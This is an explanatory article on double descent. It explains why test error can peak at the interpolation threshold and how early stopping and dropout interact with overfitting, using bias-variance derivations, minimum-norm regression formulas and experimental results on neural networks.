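# Double descent and why early stopping and dropout can fail to prevent overfitting in neural networks trained on small datasets

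## Overfitting, bias and variance: the classical account

A statistical model overfits when it matches the data used to fit it much more closely than new data from the same source. Any sample contains chance patterns that will not recur in new data, and a flexible enough model fits these along with the real ones. Neural networks, which are prediction formulas built from layers of simple connected units, are very flexible. Even a small one has thousands of adjustable numbers, called weights, and people often fit such networks to a few hundred examples or fewer.

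According to classical statistics, a model with too many parameters for its data will overfit, so the modeller should use a smaller model or constrain the large one. Neural network practitioners adopted this rule, along with standard constraints such as early stopping and dropout. In the late 2010s, however, experiments on networks of very different sizes revealed double descent, a pattern the rule does not predict, in which error on new data rises as the model grows and then falls again. The constraints also do not always help on small datasets.

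### A hundred noisy points

Suppose an output y depends on a single input x, between 0 and 1, through the curve

f(x) = 4.26 (e⁻ˣ − 4e⁻²ˣ + 3e⁻³ˣ),

which starts at 0, dips to −1 near x = 0.3 and climbs back to about −0.1 at x = 1. Each recorded y is f(x) plus noise, a random disturbance with mean zero and standard deviation 0.2 that has nothing to do with x. Somebody records y at x = 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1.00, and has to guess the curve from those hundred pairs. Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992), in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, took this example from earlier work on smoothing by Wahba and Wold.

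We now fit a network with two hidden layers (the layers between input and output) of 64 units each. It has 4,353 weights, counting the constant that each unit adds to its input. Training starts from small random weights and repeatedly changes them slightly in the direction that lowers the training error, the average squared gap between the network's outputs and the recorded values. With more than forty weights for every data point, the network can in principle train until it interpolates, meaning that its curve passes through every training point, noise included. The training error is then zero, and the curve has many small wiggles that are not in f.

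A model is judged by its test error, or out-of-sample error, which is the average error on fresh examples from the same source. Training error is a poor guide to it, so the usual practice is to divide the data. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (Scheidegger, 2026) gives typical shares of 70, 20 and 10 per cent. Of the hundred points, 70 would then be used to fit the weights, 20 (the validation set) to make decisions about the model, such as its size or when to stop training, and 10 (the test set) to estimate the finished model's test error, once, at the end. So few points give an imprecise estimate. Even for a perfect model, whose only errors are the noise itself, an average of ten squared errors has a standard error of about 45 per cent of its expected value if the noise is Gaussian. People with small datasets therefore often prefer cross-validation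 for their modelling decisions. They cut the training data into five or ten parts, hold out each part in turn while fitting on the rest, and average the scores.

A modeller who knew that f was a mixture of those three exponentials would have only three coefficients to estimate. That would be a parametric model, one whose functional form is fixed beforehand so that the data set only a few numbers. A fully nonparametric network must learn the whole relation between inputs and output from the data. According to Geman and colleagues, a parametric model needs far less data if its form is right, but if the form is wrong, more data only bring it closer to a wrong answer. With a small sample, a parametric model may still predict better even when its form is wrong, because the nonparametric one depends so heavily on which examples are in the sample. Strictly speaking, a network of fixed size, such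 as this one with 4,353 parameters, is parametric too, and Geman and colleagues concede that the distinction is somewhat artificial for a fixed training set. They use "nonparametric" for methods whose flexibility grows with the sample.

Regularisation is anything in training that favours some fits over others in order to lower test error. Early stopping ends training when the error on the validation data stops falling. The aim is to stop after the network has learned the broad shape of the curve but before it fits individual points. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units at each training step, often half of those in the hidden layers, and uses the whole network for prediction, with the weights scaled to match. *Dropout* (Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues, 2014) presents it as a way to approximate the average prediction of very many smaller networks that share weights, with little computation.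 The ridge penalty, usually called weight decay or L2 regularisation in neural networks, adds a term proportional to the squared size of the weights to the training loss. The network then keeps a wiggle that needs large weights only if the wiggle reduces the original loss by more than it increases the penalty.

### Noise, squared bias and variance

Fix one input x and imagine repeating the whole exercise many times, each time with a fresh training sample and a fresh fit. Call the resulting prediction h(x). It changes from sample to sample; let m(x) be its average over all possible samples. Now take a new observation at the same input, y = f(x) + ε, where the noise ε has mean zero and variance σ². Adding and subtracting m(x) splits the prediction error into three pieces:

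y − h(x) = ε + [f(x) − m(x)] + [m(x) − h(x)].

Square both sides and average over the training samples and the new noise. The right-hand side gives three squares and three cross terms, and all the cross terms vanish. Two of them contain ε, which has mean zero and is independent of the training sample. The remaining one is 2[f(x) − m(x)][m(x) − h(x)]. Its first bracket is a fixed number, and its second averages to zero by the definition of m(x). So

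E[(y − h(x))²] = σ² + [f(x) − m(x)]² + E[(h(x) − m(x))²].

Expected squared error is the sum of noise (σ²), squared bias and variance. Bias is the error of the average fitted model, and variance is the error that comes from the fit changing with the training sample. No model can remove the noise, but a better method could reduce the other two terms, which together make up the excess risk.

Nobody can write these terms in closed form for a 4,353-weight network, but they are easy to write for simpler methods. For example, we can use the hundred points above to predict y at x = 0.30 by averaging the recorded y values of the k points whose x is nearest 0.30. The variance of this prediction is σ²/k, or 0.04/k here, and the bias is the difference between f(0.30) and the average of f over those k points.

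| Values averaged (k) | Squared bias | Variance | Expected squared error, noise included |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0.0400 | 0.0800 |
| 5 | 0.0000 | 0.0080 | 0.0480 |
| 21 | 0.0005 | 0.0019 | 0.0424 |
| 41 | 0.0084 | 0.0010 | 0.0494 |
| 100 | 0.1393 | 0.0004 | 0.1797 |

With k = 1 the method reproduces the noise in a single recorded value, and its expected error is twice the minimum. With k = 100 it returns the average of all the recorded values, whatever the value of x. The method becomes more flexible as k decreases, so reading the table from the bottom up gives the textbook U-shaped curve.

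### The classical argument, premise by premise

The case for holding down the size of a model rests on four premises:

1. Expected squared error is the sum of noise, squared bias and variance.
2. Squared bias falls as the model grows.
3. Variance rises as the model grows.
4. The number of parameters measures how large a model is.

Test error is therefore U-shaped when plotted against the number of parameters. It falls while bias drops faster than variance rises, and climbs once variance rises faster. A modeller with a hundred examples should stay near the bottom of the U by using a small network, or a larger one with regularisation to limit its capacity (the range of patterns it can fit).

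Only premise 1 is a theorem, and it applies to squared error; a classifier's error rate has no such clean decomposition. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (Neal, 2019) collects textbook passages that infer the tradeoff from the decomposition. One, from James and co-authors, states as a general rule that with more flexible methods "the variance will increase and the bias will decrease". But two parts of a sum must move in opposite directions only if the sum stays constant, and here the sum is the test error, which the modeller hopes to change.

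Premise 2, that bias falls with size, can fail. A larger network can represent every curve that a smaller one can, but bias depends on the curves that training produces on average, not on the best curve available. Curth (2024), in *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well*, gives a counterexample using nearest-neighbour averaging. The table above evaluates predictions at x = 0.30, an input that was in the training data, so the nearest neighbour is an exact match and has no bias. A fresh input generally has no exact match. Its nearest neighbour lies some way off to one side, and an average of several neighbours around it can have less bias. Curth simulated 100 training examples with five inputs and a nonlinear relation, and measured error on fresh inputs. Squared bias was U-shaped in k. Between k = 1 and k = 10, raising k made the method less flexible but lowered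 both bias and variance. Moderate averaging gave the lowest error even when the data had no noise.

The evidence for premise 3, rising variance, comes mostly from methods simple enough for their variance to be calculated exactly. Averaging over k nearest neighbours has variance σ²/k. Linear regression with p coefficients and n examples whose inputs stay fixed has variance σ²p/n, averaged over those inputs. For the hundred points above, the three-exponential model would have variance 0.0012, and a regression with a hundred coefficients would have 0.04, as bad as copying the noise. The regression formula holds only if the data determine the coefficients uniquely, which is impossible when p exceeds n. A network with 4,353 weights and 70 training examples is far beyond that point. For neural networks, the theory that Neal surveys consists of upper bounds that grow with the number of hidden units.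 These bounds limit how large the error can be, but they don't show that a large network's error is high.

Premise 4, parameter counting, has its main support in learning theory. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a classifier is the largest number of points that it can label in every possible combination, and for many models it is roughly proportional to the number of parameters. One standard result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the test error rate of a classifier with VC dimension d fitted to m examples exceeds its training error rate by at most

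√[(8d ln(2em/d) + 8 ln(4/δ)) / m].

With m = 100, δ = 0.05 and d only 10, the margin is about 1.9. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing even for models with far fewer than thousands of weights. Defenders of such bounds, including Abu-Mostafa and co-authors in a textbook that Neal quotes, argue that the bounds are about equally loose for different models and so still rank them correctly. There is evidence against this. Srivastava and colleagues trained a network of more than 65 million weights on 60,000 images of handwritten digits, with dropout and a cap on the size of the weights, and reached an error rate of 0.95 per cent, compared with 1.01 per cent for a network with half as many units per layer. It is reasonable to reply that dropout limited the larger network's capacity, but then the number of weights can no longer serve as the measure of capacity.

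Even if squared bias falls and variance rises as a model grows more complex, test error follows a U-shaped curve only if variance eventually rises faster than squared bias falls. Neal cites work by Bühlmann and Yu on boosting, which adds up many weak predictors one at a time. Variance grows with each added predictor, but by exponentially shrinking amounts, so test error can level off and barely rise.

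Researchers have measured the bias-variance tradeoff in smoothing splines, decision trees, polynomials and nearest neighbours, all of which people use, so the classical account is not a mistake. Whether it also applies to a network with many more weights than examples depends on premises 3 and 4, which later sections test.

### Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat on learning from few examples

The statistician Ulf Grenander described the tradeoff between bias and variance as an "uncertainty principle" in the early 1950s. Geman and colleagues later brought the bias-variance decomposition to machine learning to argue against the hope that a general-purpose network with no built-in knowledge of its task could learn hard things, such as recognising objects in a scene, from examples alone.

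They accepted that a network whose size grows at a suitable pace with the sample is consistent, meaning that its predictions converge on the best possible ones as the sample becomes infinite. But for a finite sample, they wrote, "the price to pay for achieving low bias is high variance". Only more examples lower the variance of a method that makes no assumptions, and they thought the number needed for hard tasks was prohibitive. Faster or more parallel hardware does not reduce that number.

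Their warning about extrapolation follows from this. When the inputs have many dimensions, a training set of realistic size leaves most of the input space empty, and most new cases fall where there are no data. The model's predictions there depend on the defaults of the method, such as a preference for continuity, which may have nothing to do with the task. Their example is a classifier that has to learn a sine-curve boundary from points inside a rectangle. Far to the left or right of the rectangle, the boundary drawn by a nearest-neighbour method varies with the positions of a few training points at the edge if k and the sample are small. If both are large, the boundary stays near the horizontal axis, which is stable but still not a sine curve. The same problem can arise inside the rectangle if the curve has more waves but there are no more examples, because some stretches of the curve will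 have no data near them.

Two applications they discuss show when a nonparametric method is still reasonable. General Motors engineers had 470 records of engine-part castings, each with 80 process variables, and used a decision-tree method to cut their scrap rate by over 75 per cent. The records were far too few to cover an 80-dimensional space, but the engineers only needed to find one region of settings where castings usually succeeded, and never used the method to make predictions for settings unlike those in the data. Lenders assessing loan applications need predictions for every applicant, but they have thousands of past loans and only about 20 variables.

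For problems with neither advantage, Geman and colleagues recommended designing bias on purpose, by restricting the model in ways that reduce variance but do little harm on the task at hand. They tried this on handwritten digits. Nearest-neighbour classification that compared images pixel by pixel did about as well as a neural network. When they replaced the pixel comparison with a measure of how far one image has to be deformed to match another, the nearest-neighbour method improved significantly and outperformed the neural network.

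Geman and colleagues were too pessimistic on some points. They saw no reason to expect networks with hidden layers to do much better than other nonlinear methods, but networks have since come to dominate image and speech recognition. Those networks were trained on far more data than Geman and colleagues contemplated (one of the image collections in the dropout paper has 1.2 million examples), and many had knowledge about images built into the architecture, as Geman and colleagues had advised. Of these two advantages, only built-in knowledge is available to someone with a hundred examples.

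Their own measurements on neural networks only partly support their conclusion. In the sine-curve task, they drew 100 training sets of 100 points each, trained a network on each set, and computed bias and variance directly. When the class of each point was certain, the largest network, with 15 hidden units, did best. When they made the classes ambiguous near the boundary, the network with one hidden unit did best, as the classical account predicts for noisier data. The 15-unit network had 61 weights, so all of these networks had fewer weights than training examples.

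In the digit experiments, each training set held 200 images of 256 pixels, with a fifth of the pixels flipped at random. Geman and colleagues first followed a network with four hidden units through training. Bias fell and variance rose throughout. Total error on held-out digits was lowest after about 100 iterations and then rose, although the fit to the training set kept improving. They then varied the width up to 24 hidden units (more than 6,400 weights), stopping training for each width at the iteration with the lowest total error. As width increased, bias fell, while variance rose at first and then dipped in the widest networks. They attributed the dip to "convergence issues" and perhaps to stopping training early, and still held that variance increases with the number of hidden units.

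That explanation may be partly right, since choosing a separate stopping point for each width mixes the effect of width with the effect of training time. Neal reads the same plots differently, noting that variance falls over roughly the last two thirds of the range of widths in the digit experiment and was already falling between 7 and 15 hidden units in the noise-free sine task. Neal and six co-authors had earlier measured bias and variance in modern networks in *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* (2018). They found that both decrease as width increases on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and on other datasets. They knew of no published measurements of bias and variance in neural networks since 1992.

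## Why test error peaks at the interpolation threshold: linear regression worked through

Linear regression predicts an output as a weighted sum of p input variables, or features. Its expected error has an exact formula on both sides of the interpolation threshold, so it is the easiest model for seeing how variance can fall as a model grows. Neal and co-authors measured this fall in wide networks.

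Let X be the table of training inputs, with one row for each of the n examples and one column for each of the p features. The outputs are y = Xβ + ε, where β holds the true coefficients and ε is noise with variance σ² for each example. Least squares picks the coefficients b that bring Xb as close as possible to y. If p is less than n, there are more equations than unknowns, and in general no b fits every example exactly. At p = n, the interpolation threshold, the equations Xb = y have exactly one solution, barring coincidences such as two identical rows. Least squares then picks that solution, however large its coefficients are.

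### One example and one coefficient

In the smallest case, n and p are both 1. The model is y = βx + ε, and the exact fit is b = y/x = β + ε/x. If the noise ε is 0.2, the coefficient is off by 0.2 when x is 1 and by 2 when x is 0.1. In the second case, the prediction for a new input of 1 is also off by 2.

A second training example reduces the error from noise. With two inputs x₁ and x₂, least squares gives b = (x₁y₁ + x₂y₂)/(x₁² + x₂²). The noise then adds an error to b with variance σ²/(x₁² + x₂²), which is large only if both inputs are near zero.

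A second feature helps in the same way, though less obviously. With one example and two features, x₁ and x₂, infinitely many pairs of coefficients fit exactly. In the pair that is shortest as a vector, noise ε shifts the coefficients by a squared distance of ε²/(x₁² + x₂²), which has the same denominator as before. For x₁ = 0.1 and x₂ = 1, noise of 0.2 shifts the coefficients by about 0.2, compared with 2 when x₁ is the only feature.

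If the inputs are independent standard Gaussian variables, the average of 1/(sum of k squared inputs) is 1/(k − 2) when k is more than 2, and infinite when k is 1 or 2. One example with one coefficient is therefore the worst case, and adding examples or features improves it. The error is infinite only when averaged over possible training samples, and each particular sample gives a finite error. With Gaussian noise, the coefficient is off by less than σ in half of all samples, but in rare samples x is so close to zero that the error is large enough to make the average diverge.

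### Small singular values

With many features, the singular values of X play the role of x. Multiplying a coefficient vector by X scales its components along several perpendicular directions, each by a singular value. Least squares reverses this, dividing each matching component of y by the same singular value. In *Analysis of Interpolating Regression Models and the Double Descent Phenomenon*, McKelvey (2023) writes the variance of a prediction as a sum over these directions, with each term proportional to the noise variance σ² divided by the squared singular value. A singular value of 0.1 thus multiplies the noise variance in its direction by 100.

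McKelvey also proves that the smallest singular value of X cannot rise as features are added up to p = n, and cannot fall after that. Up to p = n, it is the minimum length of Xb over all vectors b of length 1. A new feature keeps every old b, with a zero in the new place, and adds others, so the minimum can only fall or stay the same. From p = n onward, it is the minimum length of Xᵀu over all vectors u with n entries and length 1. A new feature adds one entry to Xᵀu, which cannot shorten it. The amplification of noise is therefore greatest at p = n.

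How high test error rises at the threshold depends on the features. McKelvey constructs a harmless case in which the features are waves at evenly spaced frequencies, recorded at evenly spaced points. Up to p = n, the columns of X are perpendicular and equally long, so the singular values are all equal and none is close to zero. With random features, some singular values can be close to zero.

A peak also needs some error to amplify. Klishin, Kutz and Manohar (2026), in *Origins and mitigation of double descent in reduced order modeling*, reconstructed weekly maps of sea surface temperature, each with 44,219 grid points, from the readings of at most 200 sensors. They described each map as a mixture of 100 fixed patterns and estimated the 100 coefficients by least squares, so the sensors served as training examples. Error spiked when the number of sensors was close to 100, or a little earlier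 in some set-ups, but only if the readings contained measurement noise or finer detail that the 100 patterns could not represent. Without either, 100 sensors were enough to recover the map perfectly. A regularised estimator removed the spike. Engineers in this field often use exactly as many sensors as patterns, which Klishin and colleagues identify as the worst choice.

### The shortest exact fit

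Past the threshold, infinitely many coefficient vectors fit the data exactly, and the training procedure determines which one results. Gradient descent from zero ends at the minimum-norm solution, the shortest of them. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, give a brief proof:

1. Each step changes b by a multiple of Xᵀ(y − Xb), which is a weighted sum of the training examples' input vectors. Since b starts at zero, it always remains such a sum.
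2. With a small enough step size, gradient descent converges to an exact fit.
3. Any other exact fit differs from this one by a vector that changes no training prediction, and so is perpendicular to every training input. By Pythagoras, adding that vector makes b longer.

For example, if the only training example has features (1, 1) and output 2, the coefficients (2, 0), (1, 1) and (5, −3) all fit it exactly. Gradient descent from (0, 0) can only move along the direction (1, 1), so it stops at (1, 1). From any other starting point, it ends at the nearest exact fit, as Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2023) explain in *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks*. From (1, −1) it would reach (2, 0), because training never changes the difference between the two coefficients.

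When the model uses the shortest coefficient vector that fits the training data, extra features reduce the error that noise adds to its predictions. Suppose one training example has noise ε and p features, all equal to 1. The shortest way to fit the noise is to add ε/p to every coefficient. On a new example with independent features of variance 1, the resulting p errors partly cancel, and their sum has variance ε²/p. The model still fits the noise exactly, but with 100 features this variance is a hundredth of what it is with one.

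The n examples carry information about only n directions in the p-dimensional space of coefficients. The minimum-norm solution is zero in all the other directions, so it loses any part of the true β that lies in them.

### The excess risk, with numbers

*Two models of double descent for weak features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2019) calculates both effects exactly for any n and p when the features are independent standard Gaussian variables. Apart from new noise, the prediction error at a fresh input x is x·(b − β). Because the features are independent with variance 1, the square of this error, averaged over x, is the squared length of the coefficient error b − β. The excess risk is therefore the expected value of that squared length.

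For p above n, that error consists of two perpendicular pieces, so their squared lengths add:

- The lost signal is the part of β outside the span of the training inputs. That span is an n-dimensional subspace with a random orientation in p dimensions, so on average it captures a share n/p of the squared length of β. Writing r² for that squared length (the signal strength), the loss is r²(1 − n/p).
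- The fitted noise is the change in b that reproduces ε. To fit the noise in one example without disturbing the others, b has to move along the part of that example's input vector that is perpendicular to the other n − 1 input vectors. This part has p − n + 1 free dimensions, and the average of 1/(its squared length) is 1/(p − n − 1). Summed over the n examples, the contribution is σ²n/(p − n − 1).

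For p below n, no signal is lost, and the same argument applied to the columns of X gives the noise term. The result is

excess risk = σ²p/(n − p − 1) for p < n − 1,

excess risk = r²(1 − n/p) + σ²n/(p − n − 1) for p > n + 1,

and infinity for p = n − 1, n and n + 1. With 20 examples, noise variance 1 and signal strength 4, the formulas give these values:

| Features (p) | Lost signal | Fitted noise | Excess risk |
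| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 15 | 0 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 18 | 0 | 18.00 | 18.00 |
| 19 to 21 | – | infinite | infinite |
| 22 | 0.36 | 20.00 | 20.36 |
| 30 | 1.33 | 2.22 | 3.56 |
| 40 | 2.00 | 1.05 | 3.05 |
| 100 | 3.20 | 0.25 | 3.45 |
| 1,000 | 3.92 | 0.02 | 3.94 |

A model that always predicts zero has an excess risk of 4, and regression does worse than that from p = 16 to p = 27. In the second descent, excess risk falls steeply from 20.36 at p = 22 to a low of 3.05 at about p = 42, which is still almost three times the excess risk at p = 10. A second descent therefore need not reach a lower risk than models below the threshold do. Beyond p = 42, excess risk climbs back towards 4 because the coefficients shrink towards zero as p grows. If the signal is no stronger than the noise (r² ≤ σ²), no model past the threshold beats predicting zero.

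In the table, variance falls and bias rises as the model grows past the threshold, the opposite of what the classical account assumes. Only part of the lost signal counts as bias as defined in the previous section, because different samples reveal different directions of β. The average fit over all samples is (n/p)β, so squared bias is r²(1 − n/p)², and the rest of the lost signal counts as variance. At p = 40, squared bias is 1 and variance is 2.05.

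With p fixed at 40 features, the formula gives an excess risk of 3.05 for 20 examples, 4.33 for 30 and 38.2 for 38. Adding data makes predictions worse as n approaches p. Once n passes p, the excess risk falls, reaching 2.11 at 60 examples.

The peak does not appear if the model is tested at the inputs it was trained on, because the variance σ²p/n from the previous section levels off at σ² once p reaches n. *A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023) proves that double descent in prediction error is impossible in that setting.

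Gaussian features are convenient, but the shape of the curve does not depend on them. *Shaping double descent in quantum extreme learning through model design* (2026) proves the same curve for Gaussian features and notes that they are often of little practical use. Hastie and colleagues obtain the same limiting formula, as n and p grow in proportion, for any independent features with unit variance and not too many extreme values.

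### When the lowest error lies past the threshold

Each row of the table above is a different problem, because the true relation always involves exactly the p features in the model. A modeller usually has one dataset, in which the output depends on many features, and chooses how many of them to include. A model that omits relevant features is misspecified. When the features are independent, the signal in the omitted ones acts as extra noise, so σ² in the formulas grows by the squared length of the vector of omitted coefficients. Adding a relevant feature moves its contribution from the noise to the signal.

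Belkin and colleagues illustrate this with 40 examples, 100 relevant features, signal strength 1 and noise variance 0.04. They compare two ways of adding features. One is random order. The other, which they call "prescient", takes the features with the largest coefficients first, and the squared coefficients fall off as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. Their formula gives these excess risks:

| Features included | Random order | Most important first |
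| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 14 | 1.36 | 0.08 |
| 20 | 1.68 | 0.09 |
| 38 | 25.70 | 1.90 |
| 42 | 25.40 | 1.99 |
| 60 | 1.53 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

When features are added in random order, no model with fewer than 73 features beats predicting zero, and the best model uses all 100. Belkin and colleagues show that using every feature is best in this setting whenever r²/σ² exceeds D/(D − n − 1), where D is the total number of features. Here the threshold is 1.7 and the ratio is 25. A modeller who knew the order of importance would stop at 14 features and have an eighth of the excess risk. The full model is best here because we don't know which features matter, and it still recovers only about a third of the signal from 40 examples.

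Hastie and colleagues reach a similar conclusion when the supply of features is unlimited. They assume that the share of signal the model misses shrinks as (1 + p/n)⁻ᵃ, so a small a means the signal is spread over many features. If the signal is stronger than the noise and a is at most 1 + σ²/r², the lowest error lies past the threshold. The gain can be small. With r² = 5, σ² = 1 and a = 1, their formula gives the lowest risk, 4.62, at between five and six features per example, compared with 5 for predicting zero.

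Past that minimum, error rises again because every new feature adds an independent coefficient to estimate. Error need not rise again if the features overlap. In another model by Hastie and colleagues, the output depends on a few hidden variables (20 in their simulations), and each observed feature is a noisy measurement of a mixture of them. Further features average out the measurement noise without adding anything new to learn. Past the threshold, error falls steadily with p and is lowest in the limit of infinitely many features.

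The strength of the signal matters with other kinds of features too. Xu, Shen and Zhao (2026), in *Double Descent for Random Fourier Series Models*, solved regression on randomly chosen waves with noisy outputs, a case that Belkin and colleagues had solved without noise. By their formulas, the best model uses every available feature if the noise is weaker than the signal, but uses none and always predicts zero if the noise is stronger.

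These results are relevant to neural networks because some networks train almost like linear regressions. Misiakiewicz and Montanari explain that if the weights barely change during training, the output is nearly a linear function of those changes. Training then amounts to minimum-norm regression with one fixed feature per weight, except that it minimizes the distance from the starting weights instead of the length of the weight vector. This description doesn't cover networks that learn new features as they train.

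Mei and Montanari (2020), in *The generalization error of random features regression*, studied a network with one hidden layer of N units whose incoming weights are random and fixed. Training fits only the N output weights, with a ridge penalty that can shrink to zero. N can grow without changing the d-dimensional inputs. They derived the test error in the limit where N, n and d all grow in proportion.

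As the penalty goes to zero, error diverges at N = n even if the labels contain no noise, because the random units cannot reproduce the target exactly and the part they miss acts as noise. Past N = n, error falls with every increase in width. In all the plotted cases, the lowest error came from networks with far more units than training examples, provided the penalty suited the noise level. With a well-tuned penalty, the peak disappears.

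Whether such a network should interpolate depends on the ratio of signal to noise. On random inputs, each unit's output splits into a constant, a part of size μ₁ proportional to its input, and a nonlinear remainder of size μ⋆. In a very wide network, the remainders act almost like a separate feature for each training example, so the network can use them to fit the noise in the training data with little effect on its predictions for new inputs. Those predictions are equivalent to ridge regression on the original inputs with a penalty proportional to μ⋆²/μ₁², which Mei and Montanari call "self-induced" regularisation. If the signal-to-noise ratio is above a critical value, this built-in penalty already exceeds the best one, so any further penalty raises the error and the best network fits the training data almost exactly. Below that value, adding some ridge penalty lowers the error. Their formula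 for the critical value simplifies to μ₁²/μ⋆², which is about 2.75 for ReLU units (units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise).

When N and n are both proportional to d, the random features model learns only the linear part of the target, and the nonlinear part acts as noise. Wide random features therefore predict well only when the target is close to linear. Mei and Montanari checked the noise effect with 300 examples in 100 dimensions, comparing a linear target with noise of variance 0.5 to two noise-free targets whose nonlinear parts had the same variance. The test errors were nearly identical.

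### Earlier discoveries of the peak

Breiman and Freedman worked out the excess risk for Gaussian features in 1983, but only for p up to n, the left half of the curve. Results for the right half followed within a decade, many of them from physicists studying perceptrons, which are networks with a single unit. Loog, Viering and colleagues trace this literature in *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020). According to *A U-turn on Double Descent*, they credit Vallet and co-authors with what may be the first demonstration for minimum-norm linear regression, in 1989. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) dates the original discovery at least as far back as work by Opper, and Belkin and colleagues list further studies from 1991 to 1998 on regression, linear classifiers and neural networks. The name "double descent" dates from 2019, when Belkin, Hsu, Ma and Mandal reported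 the same curve in random forests, random-feature models and small trained networks.

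## Double descent in trained neural networks and effective model complexity

In linear regression, test error peaks at p = n. The features of a neural network change during training, and nobody has a formula for the test error of a trained network at each size, so researchers needed experiments to find out whether such networks also have a peak and where it lies. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2019) reported the best-known early experiments in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*.

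### The 2019 curves and the weight-reuse objection

They drew random training sets from MNIST and four other public collections: small photographs of objects (CIFAR-10), photographed house numbers (SVHN), recorded speech (TIMIT) and newsgroup posts (20-Newsgroups). Their first models were random-feature networks, like the one Mei and Montanari studied. With 10,000 training examples, test error peaked at 10,000 random units. On MNIST, the model at the peak had no predictive ability, while models with many more units beat the best of the smaller ones. The output weights were also largest at the threshold and shrank beyond it, as in minimum-norm regression.

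They then trained all the weights of networks with one hidden layer on 4,000 MNIST images. With 784 pixels and 10 classes, a network with H hidden units has 795H + 10 weights. Training minimised squared error, so each image imposed ten conditions, an output of 1 for the correct digit and 0 for each of the others. The 4,000 images therefore imposed 40,000 conditions, and the interpolation threshold appeared at about 40,000 weights, or 50 hidden units. Their general rule is that a network needs about n times K weights to interpolate n examples in K classes, or about n weights if it has a single output. By this rule, interpolating ImageNet, with about a million images in a thousand classes, would take about a billion weights, more than many of the networks then used on it had. They thought the classical U-shaped curve was the better guide for datasets of that size.

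The curve for fully trained networks has a weakness, because Belkin and colleagues changed the training procedure at the interpolation threshold, where the curve also changes. Gradient descent often gets stuck in small networks, so training error does not fall smoothly as the networks grow. To get around this, the researchers started each network below the threshold from the trained weights of a smaller one, adding small random weights for the new units. Above the threshold, they started every network from new random weights.

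Almeida (2022), in *Analyzing the Double-descent Curve in Deep Learning*, tried to reproduce the result on MNIST and concluded that weight reuse had caused it. A network that inherits trained weights starts as if it had already trained for a long time, so it overfits more. *Understanding the double descent curve in Machine Learning* (2022) reports that the curve turned exactly where the initialization scheme switched, not at the theoretical threshold. With weights reused at every size, the large networks also did badly.

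The objection does not apply to the random-feature curves, which involve no starting weights, and it does not fully explain the peak in the network curve. Belkin and colleagues had repeated the MNIST experiment with random starting weights at every size, and although the results varied much more between runs, they could still make out a peak. Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, used the same number of MNIST images and trained ten networks of each width from different starting weights. With the original labels the peak was very small, and they attribute it to a few mislabelled digits in MNIST itself. The peak grew as they corrupted more labels. Weight reuse therefore probably exaggerated a real but faint peak, which a replication without added label noise could easily miss.

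### Effective model complexity

Counting weights says nothing about how long a network trained or how noisy its labels were, yet both affect whether it can fit its data. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, proposed a measure that takes these into account. They define a training procedure T as everything that turns a training set into a fitted model, including the architecture, the optimiser, the training time and any regularisation. Its effective model complexity (EMC) is the largest number of samples that it can fit with almost no training error:

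EMC(T) = max { n : average training error of T on n samples ≤ ε }.

The average is over random training sets of size n, and ε is a small tolerance. For minimum-norm regression on p features in general position, the EMC is p. For a network, one has to find it by training on sets of different sizes.

Their hypothesis compares the EMC with the number of training examples the modeller actually has, n:

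- If the EMC is sufficiently smaller than n (the underparameterised regime), any change to the procedure that raises the EMC lowers test error.
- If the EMC is sufficiently larger than n (the overparameterised regime), any such change also lowers test error.
- If the EMC is close to n (the critical regime), such a change may lower test error or raise it.

The rising part of the classical U-shaped curve therefore falls inside the critical regime. The hypothesis covers any change that raises the EMC, not only an increase in width, so it also predicts a peak as training time grows. VC dimension, the capacity measure introduced in section one, depends only on the architecture, so it cannot explain why the peak moves when the labels become noisier or the training procedure changes.

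### Width sweeps on images

In their main experiment, Nakkiran and colleagues trained versions of ResNet18, an 18-layer image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10, with 15 per cent of the training labels replaced by random wrong ones. They varied the network's width by giving its four stages k, 2k, 4k and 8k channels, where k = 64 is the standard model. They trained every network for 4,000 epochs (passes through the training data), far longer than is usual, using Adam, a variant of gradient descent. As k increased, test error fell, rose to a peak at about the width where training error reached zero, and fell again.

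Label noise had a strong effect on the peak. On CIFAR-10 with its original labels, the ResNets' test error only levelled off near the threshold, and adding label noise produced a peak. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, a peak appeared without any added noise. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that label noise is a stand-in for a mismatch between the model and the data. If a fixed but very complicated rule scrambled some of the labels, an ideal classifier could predict them perfectly, but any network unable to learn the rule would behave as if they were noise. This matches the regression case, where the signal in omitted features acts as noise.

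Data augmentation also moved the peak. Randomly cropping and flipping the training images gave the networks many versions of each image to fit, so smaller networks could no longer reach zero training error. This moved the threshold, and the peak with it, to larger widths.

They suggest the same explanation as for regression: effectively only one model fits the training set at the threshold, but many fit it far past the threshold, and gradient descent finds one that absorbs the noise while still predicting well. They call this an intuition that is theoretically justified only for linear models.

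### When 18,000 sentences do worse than 4,000

Adding training data raises n without changing the training procedure. If the EMC was well above n, the extra examples can bring n up to it. The same experimenters showed this by training Transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, to translate German into English. They compared training sets of 4,000 and 18,000 sentences from TED talk transcripts over a range of network sizes.

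Training on 18,000 sentences instead of 4,000 lowered test loss at most network sizes, but it also shifted the whole curve towards larger networks, because fitting more sentences takes a larger network. As a result, some intermediate-sized networks translated worse when trained on 4.5 times as much data. The effect was milder on CIFAR-10 with a plain convolutional network (one that scans an image with small filters), where four times as many images gave no improvement over a range of widths.

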